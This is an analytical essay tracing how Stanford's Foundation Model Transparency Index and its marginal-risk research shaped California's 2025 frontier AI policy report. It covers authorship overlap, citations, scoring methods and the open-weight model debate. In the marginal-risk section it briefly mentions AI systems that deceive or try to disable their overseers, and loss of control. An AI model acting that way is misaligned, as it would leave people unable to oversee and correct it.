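# Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index as a source for California's frontier AI report

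## The two projects and the people they share

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University began in 2023, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about the models they build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from June 2025, was written by a group of academics at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The two projects share authors, and the California report's chapter on transparency relies on scores from the Index's 2024 edition. These shared authors and citations make it possible to trace how the research reached a state government.

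Both projects are about foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that are costly to build and can power many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper with more than a hundred authors. Its first author was Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also leads the Index, so the basic vocabulary comes from the same people. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time; examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters (or "weights"), as with Meta's Llama 3.3. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or partners.

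### The Index

The Index comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). At the launch in October 2023, Bommasani, then the center's Society Lead, said that companies in the field were becoming less transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). The team scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages it pays to the workers who prepare its training data. The Index is meant both to track the state of the industry and to encourage companies to disclose more, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

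The index has had three editions. The first covered 10 developers, and the second, in May 2024, covered 14. The third, in December 2025, covered 13 and used revised indicators. It came out six months after the California report, so only the first two editions could have informed that report.

### From a vetoed bill to a report

The California report grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the state legislature passed in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the bill would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train and to limit any risks they found. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener named the large risks at issue as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons.

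Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated systems by their size rather than their use, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large model. In a passage of the veto message quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he also rejected any solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities."

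On the same day, Newsom asked three people to help work out an alternative: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-director of HAI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), asked for "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks. The request already included the emphasis on evidence that runs through the California report, so a Stanford paper isn't needed to explain it.

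Li was not a neutral choice. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Fortune noted that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The New Republic, in *Risk Assessment*, later pointed out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed the company. The concern about these commercial ties is separate from whether academics on the project relied too heavily on their own publications.

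The three co-leads named their project the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (the Working Group). In December 2024, the Working Group promised in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to publish a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer. The draft would include a review of recent research and "input from scholars at their institutions." The Working Group kept to the timetable and released the draft on March 18, 2025, after 24 people had reviewed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

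Reactions to the draft were mostly favorable. CalMatters, a California news site, reported that Wiener and a technology trade association praised it. Wiener was weighing which recommendations to put into a narrower bill, SB 53. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that the draft mainly told the state to wait and see. The Working Group accepted public comments until April 8 and received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. It did not publish them, but some senders published their own, including Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*.

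The final report appeared on June 17, 2025. Bommasani and colleagues say its main additions were new evidence on the risks of frontier models, a fuller treatment of open models, an acknowledgment that forced disclosure may raise free-speech problems, and sharper criticism of rules that apply only above a set amount of training computation. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the report's two lead writers, said the federal conversation had "completely shifted" since the draft.

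The authors take no position on any particular bill. They offer eight principles instead, under the motto "trust but verify":

1. Targeted rules should balance the benefits of AI against its material risks.
2. Policymakers should draw on many kinds of evidence, including modeling, simulation and history, and not only on harms that have already happened.
3. Early design choices deserve care, because they are hard to undo.
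4. Policy should align companies' incentives with consumer protection and reward good safety practice.
5. More transparency is needed where the public lacks information.
6. Protection for whistleblowers, evaluation by independent outsiders and public disclosure are the main means of getting it.
7. Governments should collect reports of harm after AI products are in use (adverse event reporting).
8. The thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers should fit the purpose of the rule.

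The Index bears most directly on the fifth and sixth. The other six rest largely on other material.

### Who worked on both

The California report has 23 authors: the three co-leads, two lead writers, five senior advisors and a writing and editing group of 13. Fourteen were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. The Index has had nine authors over its three editions. Four people are on both lists.

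Bommasani is the main link between the two projects. He was first author of the 2023 and 2024 Index and then, with Singer, a lead writer of the California report. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who co-advised Bommasani's doctorate, co-wrote both editions and was a senior advisor to the Working Group. Daniel Zhang co-wrote the 2023 edition but not the 2024 one, and belonged to the writing and editing group. Alexander Wan was also in that group but joined the Index later, as first author of the 2025 edition, so Wan's role there can't explain anything the California report took from the Index.

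Kevin Klyman, Nestor Maslej and Betty Xiong of Stanford, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Shayne Longpre of MIT worked on every edition of the Index but did not co-author the California report. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition, lists all five as authors. Of the seven people who wrote the 2024 Index, the edition whose scores the report uses, only Bommasani and Liang also co-authored the report.

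The overlap between the two projects is somewhat wider than the author lists suggest. Li co-directs the institute that houses the Index's research center. At least one of the draft's 24 reviewers had helped make some of the arguments he was reviewing. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, had written six of the works in the final reference list with Bommasani.

One of the two lead writers had helped design the Index's indicators and score companies against them, so he already knew the results. This does not establish who wrote the transparency chapter. Bommasani and colleagues state only that work in the writing and editing group "varied" and included first drafts, editing and analysis of the feedback; they do not name the writers of individual chapters. Other descriptions of the authorship don't settle it either. On his website Bommasani calls himself "the lead author" of the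 report, while the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), named only Li, Cuéllar and Chayes as authors.

The report also states that the scholars who helped the co-leads were "acting in their own, independent capacity" and that the text does not represent the positions of their institutions. This is a reason not to call it a Stanford document, despite the 14 Stanford names. The statement has no bearing on how far the authors relied on their own earlier research. The reference list is better evidence of that.

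### What the report cites

Bommasani is an author of 15 of the 145 references. Liang is an author of 11, all with Bommasani. Twenty-one of the references name at least one of the report's 23 authors.

These 15 works are spread unevenly across the chapters. The chapter on transparency cites 43 works, and Bommasani wrote or co-wrote nine of them. He wrote or co-wrote three of the eight works cited in the short chapter on thresholds, and one of the 22 in the chapter on adverse event reporting. The longest chapter, which draws lessons from the history of the internet, tobacco and the energy industry, cites 44 works and none of his, so the Stanford research did not supply the historical argument.

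Four of the 15 come from groups that other people led, such as the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. The remaining eleven came out of Stanford or from the Index team's members at Princeton and MIT. Besides the 2021 paper on foundation models and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they are:

- two papers from 2024 on open models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*;
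- *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022);
- *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), on a set format for company disclosures;
- *Ecosystem Graphs*, which maps the supply chain around foundation models;
- *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), on legal protection for outsiders who test models for flaws;
- *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), on whether disclosure, licensing and auditing are feasible;
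- *Drawing Lines* (2023), on sorting foundation models into tiers;
- *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025), which all three co-leads signed.

| Earlier work | Chapter of the California report | Point it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and Risks | Introduction; transparency | What a foundation model is; its general-purpose character |
| Evidence-based AI Policy | Introduction | Basing policy on evidence, and making rules that generate more |
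| Societal Impact of Open Models | Introduction; transparency | Judging AI by the risk it adds; trade-offs of open models |
| Governing Open Models | Introduction; transparency | The same test of added risk; open weights allow closer inspection |
| 2024 Index | Transparency | Scores showing where developers disclose least |
| Transparency Reports | Transparency | What to disclose, and to whom |
| Community Norms | Transparency | The variety of ways to release a model |
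| Safe Harbor | Transparency | Protecting outside evaluators; "good faith" reporting by whistleblowers |
| Ecosystem Graphs | Transparency; thresholds | Tracking how people use models; differences among developers |
| Alignment Problem | Adverse event reporting | How to set up a reporting system, and its use to regulators |
| Drawing Lines | Thresholds | Choosing a threshold; the limits of training computation as a measure |

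The California report's reference list does not include the 2023 Index. An ordinary explanation is that the 2024 edition had newer scores for more companies. But the 2024 team used the same 100 indicators, which the 2023 paper had defined. The report therefore depends on the 2023 paper's choices about what counts as transparency without citing it.

The authors also disclosed their own involvement inconsistently. In the chapter on adverse event reporting, they build on a recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, and disclose in a footnote that some of them had helped write it. In the transparency chapter, they call the Index "a key resource" but include no such note. Readers can find the overlap through the reference list, which names Bommasani and Liang, but a legislator who read only the chapter would not learn of it.

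Different authors might also have used the Index. Wan and colleagues describe it as one of the only metrics designed for AI companies that anyone has tracked over time. They are describing their own project, but if they are roughly right, any group that wanted numbers on company disclosure in early 2025 would have had few other sources. A different group might still have given those numbers less room, or based the case for disclosure on something else, such as the safety policies that companies had already published. The citation count doesn't show which of these would have happened.

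## How the Index measures disclosure and how the report used its scores

The California report's chapter on transparency relies mainly on five percentages from the 2024 Index, all below 50, to measure how much AI companies disclose. How well these figures support a case for new rules depends on what the Index team counted and for which companies.

### How developers earn points

The indicators concern a developer's flagship model, meaning its most important one. Each yes earns one point, so totals run from 0 to 100. In the first two editions the indicators fell into three domains:

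- 32 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the labor of the people who prepare it, and computing power;
- 33 model indicators cover the model's size, capabilities and risks, and its developer's efforts to reduce those risks;
- 35 downstream indicators cover how the developer distributes the model, what rules users must follow, and how the model affects society.

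The domains divide into 23 smaller categories, such as training data or usage policy.

To get a point, a developer has to state the information outright. A developer that trained its model on its own computers gets no point for disclosing who owns the hardware unless it says so, even if it considers this obvious. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team requires explicit statements so that anyone could repeat the scoring. Two researchers separately score every developer on every indicator, then discuss and settle their disagreements. In both editions, they agreed on about 85% of the scores before discussion. Developers then see their results and can contest them.

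For the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) searched for public information on 10 developers. They counted what was available by September 15, 2023, according to Stanford CRFM. After eight of the companies contested some of their scores, the mean was 37 out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. On 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one company earned the point, which suggests that most of the disclosures were practical for a business to make.

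A search like this can miss information that a company has published, so in 2024 the team asked 19 developers to report on all 100 indicators themselves, and 14 did. Over several weeks of emails and video calls, companies could clarify their answers or release something new to earn a point. The mean score rose to 58, and scores ranged from 33 to 85. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators.

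The new method accounts for much of the rise. The new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44 in 2024. Some were substantial, such as when Writer, which sells language models to businesses, revealed that it had trained its flagship model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Others took little effort. The largest group concerned data workers, mostly because several companies clarified that they didn't use any.

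### Where the report's percentages come from

Four of the five percentages correspond to categories of the Index. The point totals in the last column can be calculated from the percentages and the number of indicators.

| Category | Indicators | 2023 score | 2024 score | Points earned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 | 20% | 34% | 47 or 48 of 140 |
| Risks | 7 | 24% | 47% | 46 of 98 |
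| Mitigations (measures to reduce risks) | 5 | 26% | 31% | 22 of 70 |
| Downstream impact | 7 | 11% | 15% | 15 of 98 |

The body text of the 2024 paper gives the scores for training data, mitigations and impact, but not the 47% for risks. A score of 46 points out of 98 would round to 47%.

The California report printed an average score of 15% for the Index's impact category. This category covers whether a developer discloses how it monitors use of the model, how many applications run on it, which market sectors and individuals it affects, how much people use it, where they use it, and how they can seek redress for harm. Seven indicators for 14 developers make 98 possible points, so an average that rounds to 15% means the developers earned exactly 15 points. All 15 came from the indicators for monitoring, applications and redress, where developers earned 36% of the 42 possible points. No developer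 earned a point for market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geography. This complete lack of information about who uses these models and where would have been a stronger fact for the report than the average.

The fifth percentage is harder to trace. The chapter opens with 34% for "training data" and later gives 32% for "data sourcing." The 34% covers the Index's whole data category, which includes the data's size, filtering, and origin. The Index has no category called data sourcing, and the Working Group doesn't list the indicators it used. Presumably it picked a smaller set on the data's origin. A score of 9 out of 28 points on two indicators would give 32%, and so would 18 out of 56 on four. The Foundation Model Transparency Index team publishes every score on GitHub, so readers can test possible combinations. Readers shouldn't have to work this out themselves, although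 the difference of two percentage points doesn't affect the argument.

The Working Group also made a small error in describing downstream impact as the area where transparency was worst. This is true among the 13 larger categories that the 2024 paper charts, but developers did even worse on data access, which covers whether outsiders can search or obtain the training data. They scored 7% on data access, down from 20% in 2023, and no other category declined. The 2024 paper attributes this to legal risk, since training data may contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

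A bigger problem is that the averages describe a different set of companies from the one the California report is about. The Working Group presented them as evidence about "the most influential foundation model developers." But the averages weight every company equally, so Adept and Writer count as much as Google and OpenAI. The report's introduction names eight frontier models from eight companies. The 2024 Index covered only four of those companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and it scored them on older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. It had no scores for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent or xAI.

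The Working Group had no newer scores to use, but it could have warned readers about the mismatch. Including the missing companies probably wouldn't have weakened its case, because three of the four entered the Index in the 2025 edition and none of those three scored well, including xAI, which scored 14.

### Five priority areas

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues chose five areas in which developers should disclose more. They described these as areas of widespread opacity with clear arguments for disclosure. Index scores support only three of the five.

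| Priority area | Index score in the report | Other evidence or examples in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 32% for data sourcing | Existing disclosure laws in California and the EU |
| Safety practices | 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations | Voluntary company commitments; EU rules |
| Security practices | None | RAND's study of how to protect model weights |
| Pre-deployment testing | None | Epoch AI's test of OpenAI's o3 in mathematics |
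| Downstream impact | 15% | Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for |

None of the Index's 100 indicators covered how developers prevent the theft of model weights, so the Working Group had to rely on a study by RAND, a research organization, for information on security. The study described protections such as access controls and insider threat detection. For several of these protections, the public couldn't tell whether leading developers had adopted them.

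The report's treatment of pre-deployment testing is more puzzling, because the Index had relevant scores that the report did not cite. Developers earned 89% in the capabilities category, which suggests that they readily publish tests of what their models do well. But only five of the 14 earned the point for evaluating unintentional harm, such as bias, and only four did for intentional harm, such as disinformation. These counts would have supported the Working Group's argument better than the single incident it cited. The Working Group did add questions about how long outside testers had access to the model, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to publish. The 2024 Index covered whether third parties had evaluated a model, but not those details.

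The Working Group left out several topics on which companies had scored badly, most clearly data labor. The data labor score rose from 17% to 50% in 2024, but it was only 36% without the three companies that said they used no outside workers. Among companies that acknowledged using outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them. In the 2023 Index, Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to look first at data labor and downstream impact, which had some of the lowest scores. The California report discusses impact but mentions paid human labor only as one way to obtain data.

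The report's stated scope explains part of this. The Working Group excluded the future of work and the environmental effects of data centers, which would also explain why the report omits the Index's indicators on energy and carbon emissions. But the pay of data workers is a different subject from the future of work, and it isn't obvious why the report left it out. The report also didn't use the score for trustworthiness evaluations (29%), which was lower than the one for mitigations, so the five priorities can't simply be a list of the Index's worst results. The Working Group used the scores where they fitted its own view of what the public most needed to know.

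### What a point is worth

The Index gives points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. A company that disclosed paying data workers very little would earn the same point as one that disclosed paying them well. OpenAI gained one point between 2023 and 2024, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. A transparency index should reward disclosures like that, so a high score is not evidence of safety. The Working Group used the scores only as measures of disclosure.

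Two other features of the method push scores upward. The researchers usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point. In 2024 each company also chose which model to submit, and the team could not check whether it was the company's most important one. Both features suggest that actual disclosure was, if anything, lower than the California report's percentages. Some companies that sell mainly to businesses complained instead that the method made their scores too low. They asked the team to mark certain indicators "not applicable," which the yes-or-no format did not allow.

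Members of the project did the scoring, although the 2024 paper raises the possibility of using independent scorers. The paper also discloses the team's ties to industry. Shayne Longpre, for example, had worked in 2023 on projects affiliated with BigCode, an open research collaboration whose joint entry with Hugging Face and ServiceNow came first in 2024.

The most detailed criticism appeared in the same month as the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They acknowledged an interest because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the Index, or belonged to institutions that had.

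Much of the critics' argument concerned weighting. Every indicator counts for one point, and they calculated that releasing a model's weights and training data earned only three points out of 100. Researchers need both to check a developer's claims. GPT-4 scored 48 although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model, and the critics thought a research community's index would give it zero. The Index team replied that releasing weights earns points on six indicators, but the critics pointed out that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six.

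The critics also found errors in the scoring. For example, the Index team had marked BLOOMZ down for not disclosing who owned the computers used in training, though its paper did say. By the critics' own count, the model deserved 85, when the highest score in the Index was 54. They also objected that some questions made no sense for a free research model, such as how the developer handles user data. The Index team answered that it would award those points to any developer that said it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for failing to deny something that nobody suspected.

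This dispute is largely about whom transparency is for. A scientist who wants to reproduce a model needs its weights and data, but a state legislature has more use for information about risk management and the model's effects on the public, so the Index's broader definition suits California's purposes better. The critics are more persuasive about the total score, since one number that combines such different things is hard to interpret. The Working Group avoided most of this problem by quoting category scores and no totals.

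One of their objections does apply to the California report. Hugging Face could not know how many people BLOOMZ affected, because anyone could download the model and use it privately. Six of the 14 developers in the 2024 Index had released the weights of their flagship models, and even developers of closed models often depend on their business customers to learn how people use the models. Developers therefore missed some of the points for impact because they did not have the information. The Working Group recognized this difficulty and suggested that companies that host models for download or use could publish regular figures.

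The critics' prediction that the Index would become a "pay-to-win game" for large companies has held up less well. They expected firms with the staff to write extensive documentation to score highest. In 2024, however, the three best scores went to the BigCode entry and two start-ups, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs, while Amazon came second to last. Wan and colleagues did find in 2025 that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and worked closely with the Index team. But some of the richest companies have not made that effort.

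### The missing average and the fall in 2025

The transparency chapter mentions neither the 2024 mean of 58 nor its rise from 37. Leaving out the mean does little harm because it is so hard to interpret. The rise is more relevant to a legislator choosing between voluntary and mandatory disclosure, because the companies had made these disclosures voluntarily and scores had improved in all four categories that the Working Group cited.

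The chapter would have been fairer if it had mentioned the improvement, and the case for disclosure rules would still have held. Much of the rise came from the new method, the impact score had improved by only four points, and the 2024 paper encouraged policymakers to consider intervening where there had been little progress.

The mean score fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the progress made in 2024. That is too strong, because the team changed both the indicators and the companies it scored. It kept only one of the seven indicators on impact, for instance. The new ones cover details such as the number of monthly users of a developer's main products and the five largest businesses using the model. The team also raised the standard for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

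Only nine of the 13 companies had taken part in 2024. Two of that year's three best performers, Aleph Alpha and the BigCode group, were no longer included, and the four newcomers included the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney. The researchers also partly returned to their earlier way of collecting information. Seven companies submitted their own reports, while for the other six the researchers searched for public information with the help of AI agents and checked the findings by hand. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score dropped by 37 points. The totals don't show how much of that drop came from a change in Mistral's openness. A fair comparison would include only the nine returning companies and the indicators that stayed the same.

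Some of the decline looks real. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years, yet their scores fell by 29 and 14 points, although the harder questions may explain part of this. The clearest evidence comes from AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 disclosed none of these.

The new edition is also relevant to California's choice of priorities. Training data and downstream impact were again among the most opaque topics, even though the questions had changed. The team added an indicator on how developers prevent the theft of their models, so the Index now covers the one priority area for which the Working Group had found no indicator.

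## Marginal risk and open models

The Working Group also took from the Stanford research a test for judging which dangers of AI call for new policy. The test is based on marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing technologies already make possible. If a chatbot gives harmful instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk may be small.

The researchers developed the test for a dispute over open-weight models. A developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines how far such models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or older technologies. Five of its 25 authors later co-wrote the California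 report: Bommasani, Liang, Zhang, and two of the report's senior advisors, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Others worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release open models and so had an interest in the answer.

### Six steps for assessing a misuse risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modeling, a method used in computer security. An assessment of one type of misuse should:

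1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal;
4. give evidence of what open models add, considering those risks and defenses;
5. consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

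One of their examples is the automated search for security flaws in software. Possible attackers range from lone hackers to governments, and they had tools for this, some of them free, long before foundation models. Defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws first. They also pay outsiders who report flaws, and they layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. Closed models weren't clearly safer, because a developer can't easily tell an attacker's request from a legitimate security check. Defenders could also add AI to their own tools. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance toward attackers.

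The framework doesn't always favor open models. When the authors applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable and the plausible defenses difficult. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models made them much easier for nonexperts to produce, and there were documented victims. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible.

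Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse. Only one study, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fully addressed every step. Among the others, a study of whether open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses identified the threat clearly but did not compare the models' help with what was already on the internet. It also did not consider existing controls on buying laboratory materials.

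The authors cautioned that an incomplete assessment isn't necessarily wrong. A study that leaves out the comparison shows neither that open models add risk nor that they are safe. The authors also picked the seven studies themselves and did not require them to have compared open models with anything. The result shows a gap in the research on these topics but provides little evidence about the size of the risks.

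### Rules that burden open developers more

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief for Stanford HAI, argues that where open models add little risk, rules that mainly hurt their developers are hard to justify. The group developed the argument in a 2024 *Science* article with the same title. Four of the article's ten authors, Bommasani, Liang, Ho and Zhang, also co-wrote the California report.

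They argued that a rule can treat all developers alike on paper and still burden open developers more. One example is a law that makes developers liable for whatever people generate with their models, including modified versions. The developer of a closed model can add filters or cut off a user, but an open developer has no control over copies that other people have altered. A requirement to watermark all AI-generated content raises a similar problem if the law holds the original developer responsible.

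Proposals to license only models that need a great deal of computing power would miss the image models behind some of the best-documented harms, because those models need far less. The brief recommended looking for better points of control downstream of the models, such as the online platforms that spread disinformation or the companies that sell biological sequences.

An unequal burden can be fair. The inability to control copies is also the main reason to worry about open models, so a stricter rule could be reasonable where the marginal risk is high. The argument therefore depends on the evidence about risk, which its authors described as quite limited.

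The Working Group used little of this argument in the California report. It cited the *Science* article twice, once for marginal risk and once for the research that open weights make possible. Neither citation concerns unequal burdens. The Working Group came closest to that issue when it acknowledged that open developers may be unable to track how people use their models.

### A wider question in the California report

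In the introduction to the California report, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to "center their calculus around the marginal risk." They cite works on open models and a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was required to advise President Biden on open-weight models.

The NTIA report isn't an independent source for the idea. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a blog post by five of the researchers who wrote the open-models paper of the same title, tied their work to the agency's request for public comment. NTIA's report then cited the paper and a comment from Bommasani and others. But the approach had support well beyond Stanford. NTIA found that commenters generally agreed with it, and the report quoted Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, several civil society groups and the Johns Hopkins Center for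 Health Security.

The three sources use different baselines:

| Source | Subject | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Open models | Closed models or older technologies |
| NTIA | Future open-weight releases | Closed models, other technologies, and weights already released |
| California report, by Bommasani and colleagues | All foundation models | Earlier technologies, such as search engines |

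The wider question suits a report about the whole industry. If an open model and a closed one give equally useful help with a cyberattack, the open model adds no risk compared with the closed one, but both may add a great deal compared with a search engine. The California version can therefore support rules for every frontier developer, though it can't show whether open developers need different ones.

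The Working Group also applied marginal risk to more kinds of harm. Kapoor and colleagues had limited their framework to intentional misuse and explicitly excluded AI takeover scenarios. The Working Group recommended marginal risk after discussing hacking, biological attacks, large-scale disruption of the labor market, and loss of control over AI systems. Comparing AI with existing technology is of little use for assessing loss of control, because a search engine doesn't try to disable the people overseeing it and almost all of the risk is therefore new. The Working Group later described the risks from deceptive AI systems as "unique to AI compared to other technologies."

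The California report explains marginal risk in a single question and leaves out the six steps of the method. Some commenters on the draft said the term was jargon that needed clarifying, and the final version refers them to that same short passage. The report also omits a warning by Kapoor and colleagues that their framework is not enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of. The Working Group's first principle, on balancing benefits and material risks, partly fills this gap.

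### New evidence from the developers

The final report's section on changes since the veto of SB 1047 is a good test of the concept of marginal risk. The 2023 brief had played down the danger that language models would help people make biological weapons. It noted that the supposedly dangerous information was already on Wikipedia, and that an attacker would still need equipment and laboratory experience. Kapoor and colleagues added that two studies from early 2024 had found that language models gave no significant advantage over using the internet.

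By 2025, developers' own reports looked more worrying. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold, set below the level at which a model could cut the resources needed for a serious cyberattack by a factor of ten.

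Google measures how much cheaper an attack becomes, which fits the idea of marginal risk well. Other evidence in the section fits less well. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, which shows that the model knows a lot of virology but not how much more likely an attack has become. The section doesn't report what novices could do with a search engine alone, or which existing defenses would stop them. The new evidence was a good reason to give the risk more weight than it had in the 2023 brief, but the Working Group did not carry out the comparison it recommended to policymakers.

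The examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also involve closed models, whose developers can add safeguards and monitor users. An equally capable open-weight model would offer much weaker protection. Legislators would have learned of this difference from the narrower comparison between open and closed models, but not from the wider question.

### A baseline that moves

NTIA's baseline includes weights that developers have already released, so it rises with each new model. This can hide a gradual buildup of risk. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk of some attack by 5% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the risk would end up 63% higher than at the start.

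NTIA chose this baseline because a restriction can't undo past releases, so anyone deciding whether to restrict the next model needs to know what risk that model would add. The agency applied the baseline mainly to policies that restrict the release of weights. It also warned that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, and their second step requires a description of the existing risk, which would reveal a buildup of risk if assessors repeated it over time.

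These replies work only if someone tracks the total risk. Comparing a model with the latest models helps with decisions about a single release, but decisions about shared defenses, such as screening DNA orders, should depend on how much risk has built up. The California report's comparison with earlier technologies is better for decisions about shared defenses because its baseline stays fixed. The report's wording weakens this advantage somewhat, since it refers to risks that society is "accustomed to," and people may become accustomed to AI as well.

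Timing is another difficulty. Researchers mostly study models that are already available, and NTIA noted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after release. NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and favored gathering evidence first. The Working Group likewise treated the inconclusive evidence as a reason for rules that would produce more evidence.

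The concept was still in use in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, but notes that most evaluations still don't make these comparisons systematically. It also warns that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm will follow, since fine-tuning by users may later weaken a model's safeguards. To address this, it proposes triggers for further evaluation. However, it reserves the most intensive scrutiny for open models that surpass the best closed ones, so an open model slightly behind a very dangerous closed model would get less scrutiny than it deserves.

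### Openness is not the same as transparency

A developer can release a model's weights and still say almost nothing about its training data or its effects on the public. Outsiders can run their own tests on an open model, which allows some research that isn't possible with closed models. But as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the weights don't reveal where the data came from, how the developer treated its workers, or who uses the model.

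The Working Group made this distinction too, and noted that open-weight developers scored higher on average in the 2024 Index, especially on disclosing how they built their models. The 2023 brief reported a 20-percentage-point gap in the Index's first edition. The Working Group's California report mentions this tendency just before explaining that the EU exempts open models from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk.

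The 2025 Index shows why the average is a poor basis for such an exemption. Wan and colleagues again found that open developers disclosed more on average, but the five companies fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. These figures imply an average of about 50 for the five open developers and 35 for the other eight companies. Without IBM, which scored 95, the open developers' average drops to about 39, and most of the gap disappears.

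A company's customers may affect its transparency score more than its release strategy does. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer outscored AI21 Labs although it is not one of the open developers. Among the low scorers, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports but Meta did, so participation can't fully explain the low scores. These three companies are more relevant to California than IBM and AI21 Labs, because the Working Group's examples of frontier models include theirs but none from the other two.

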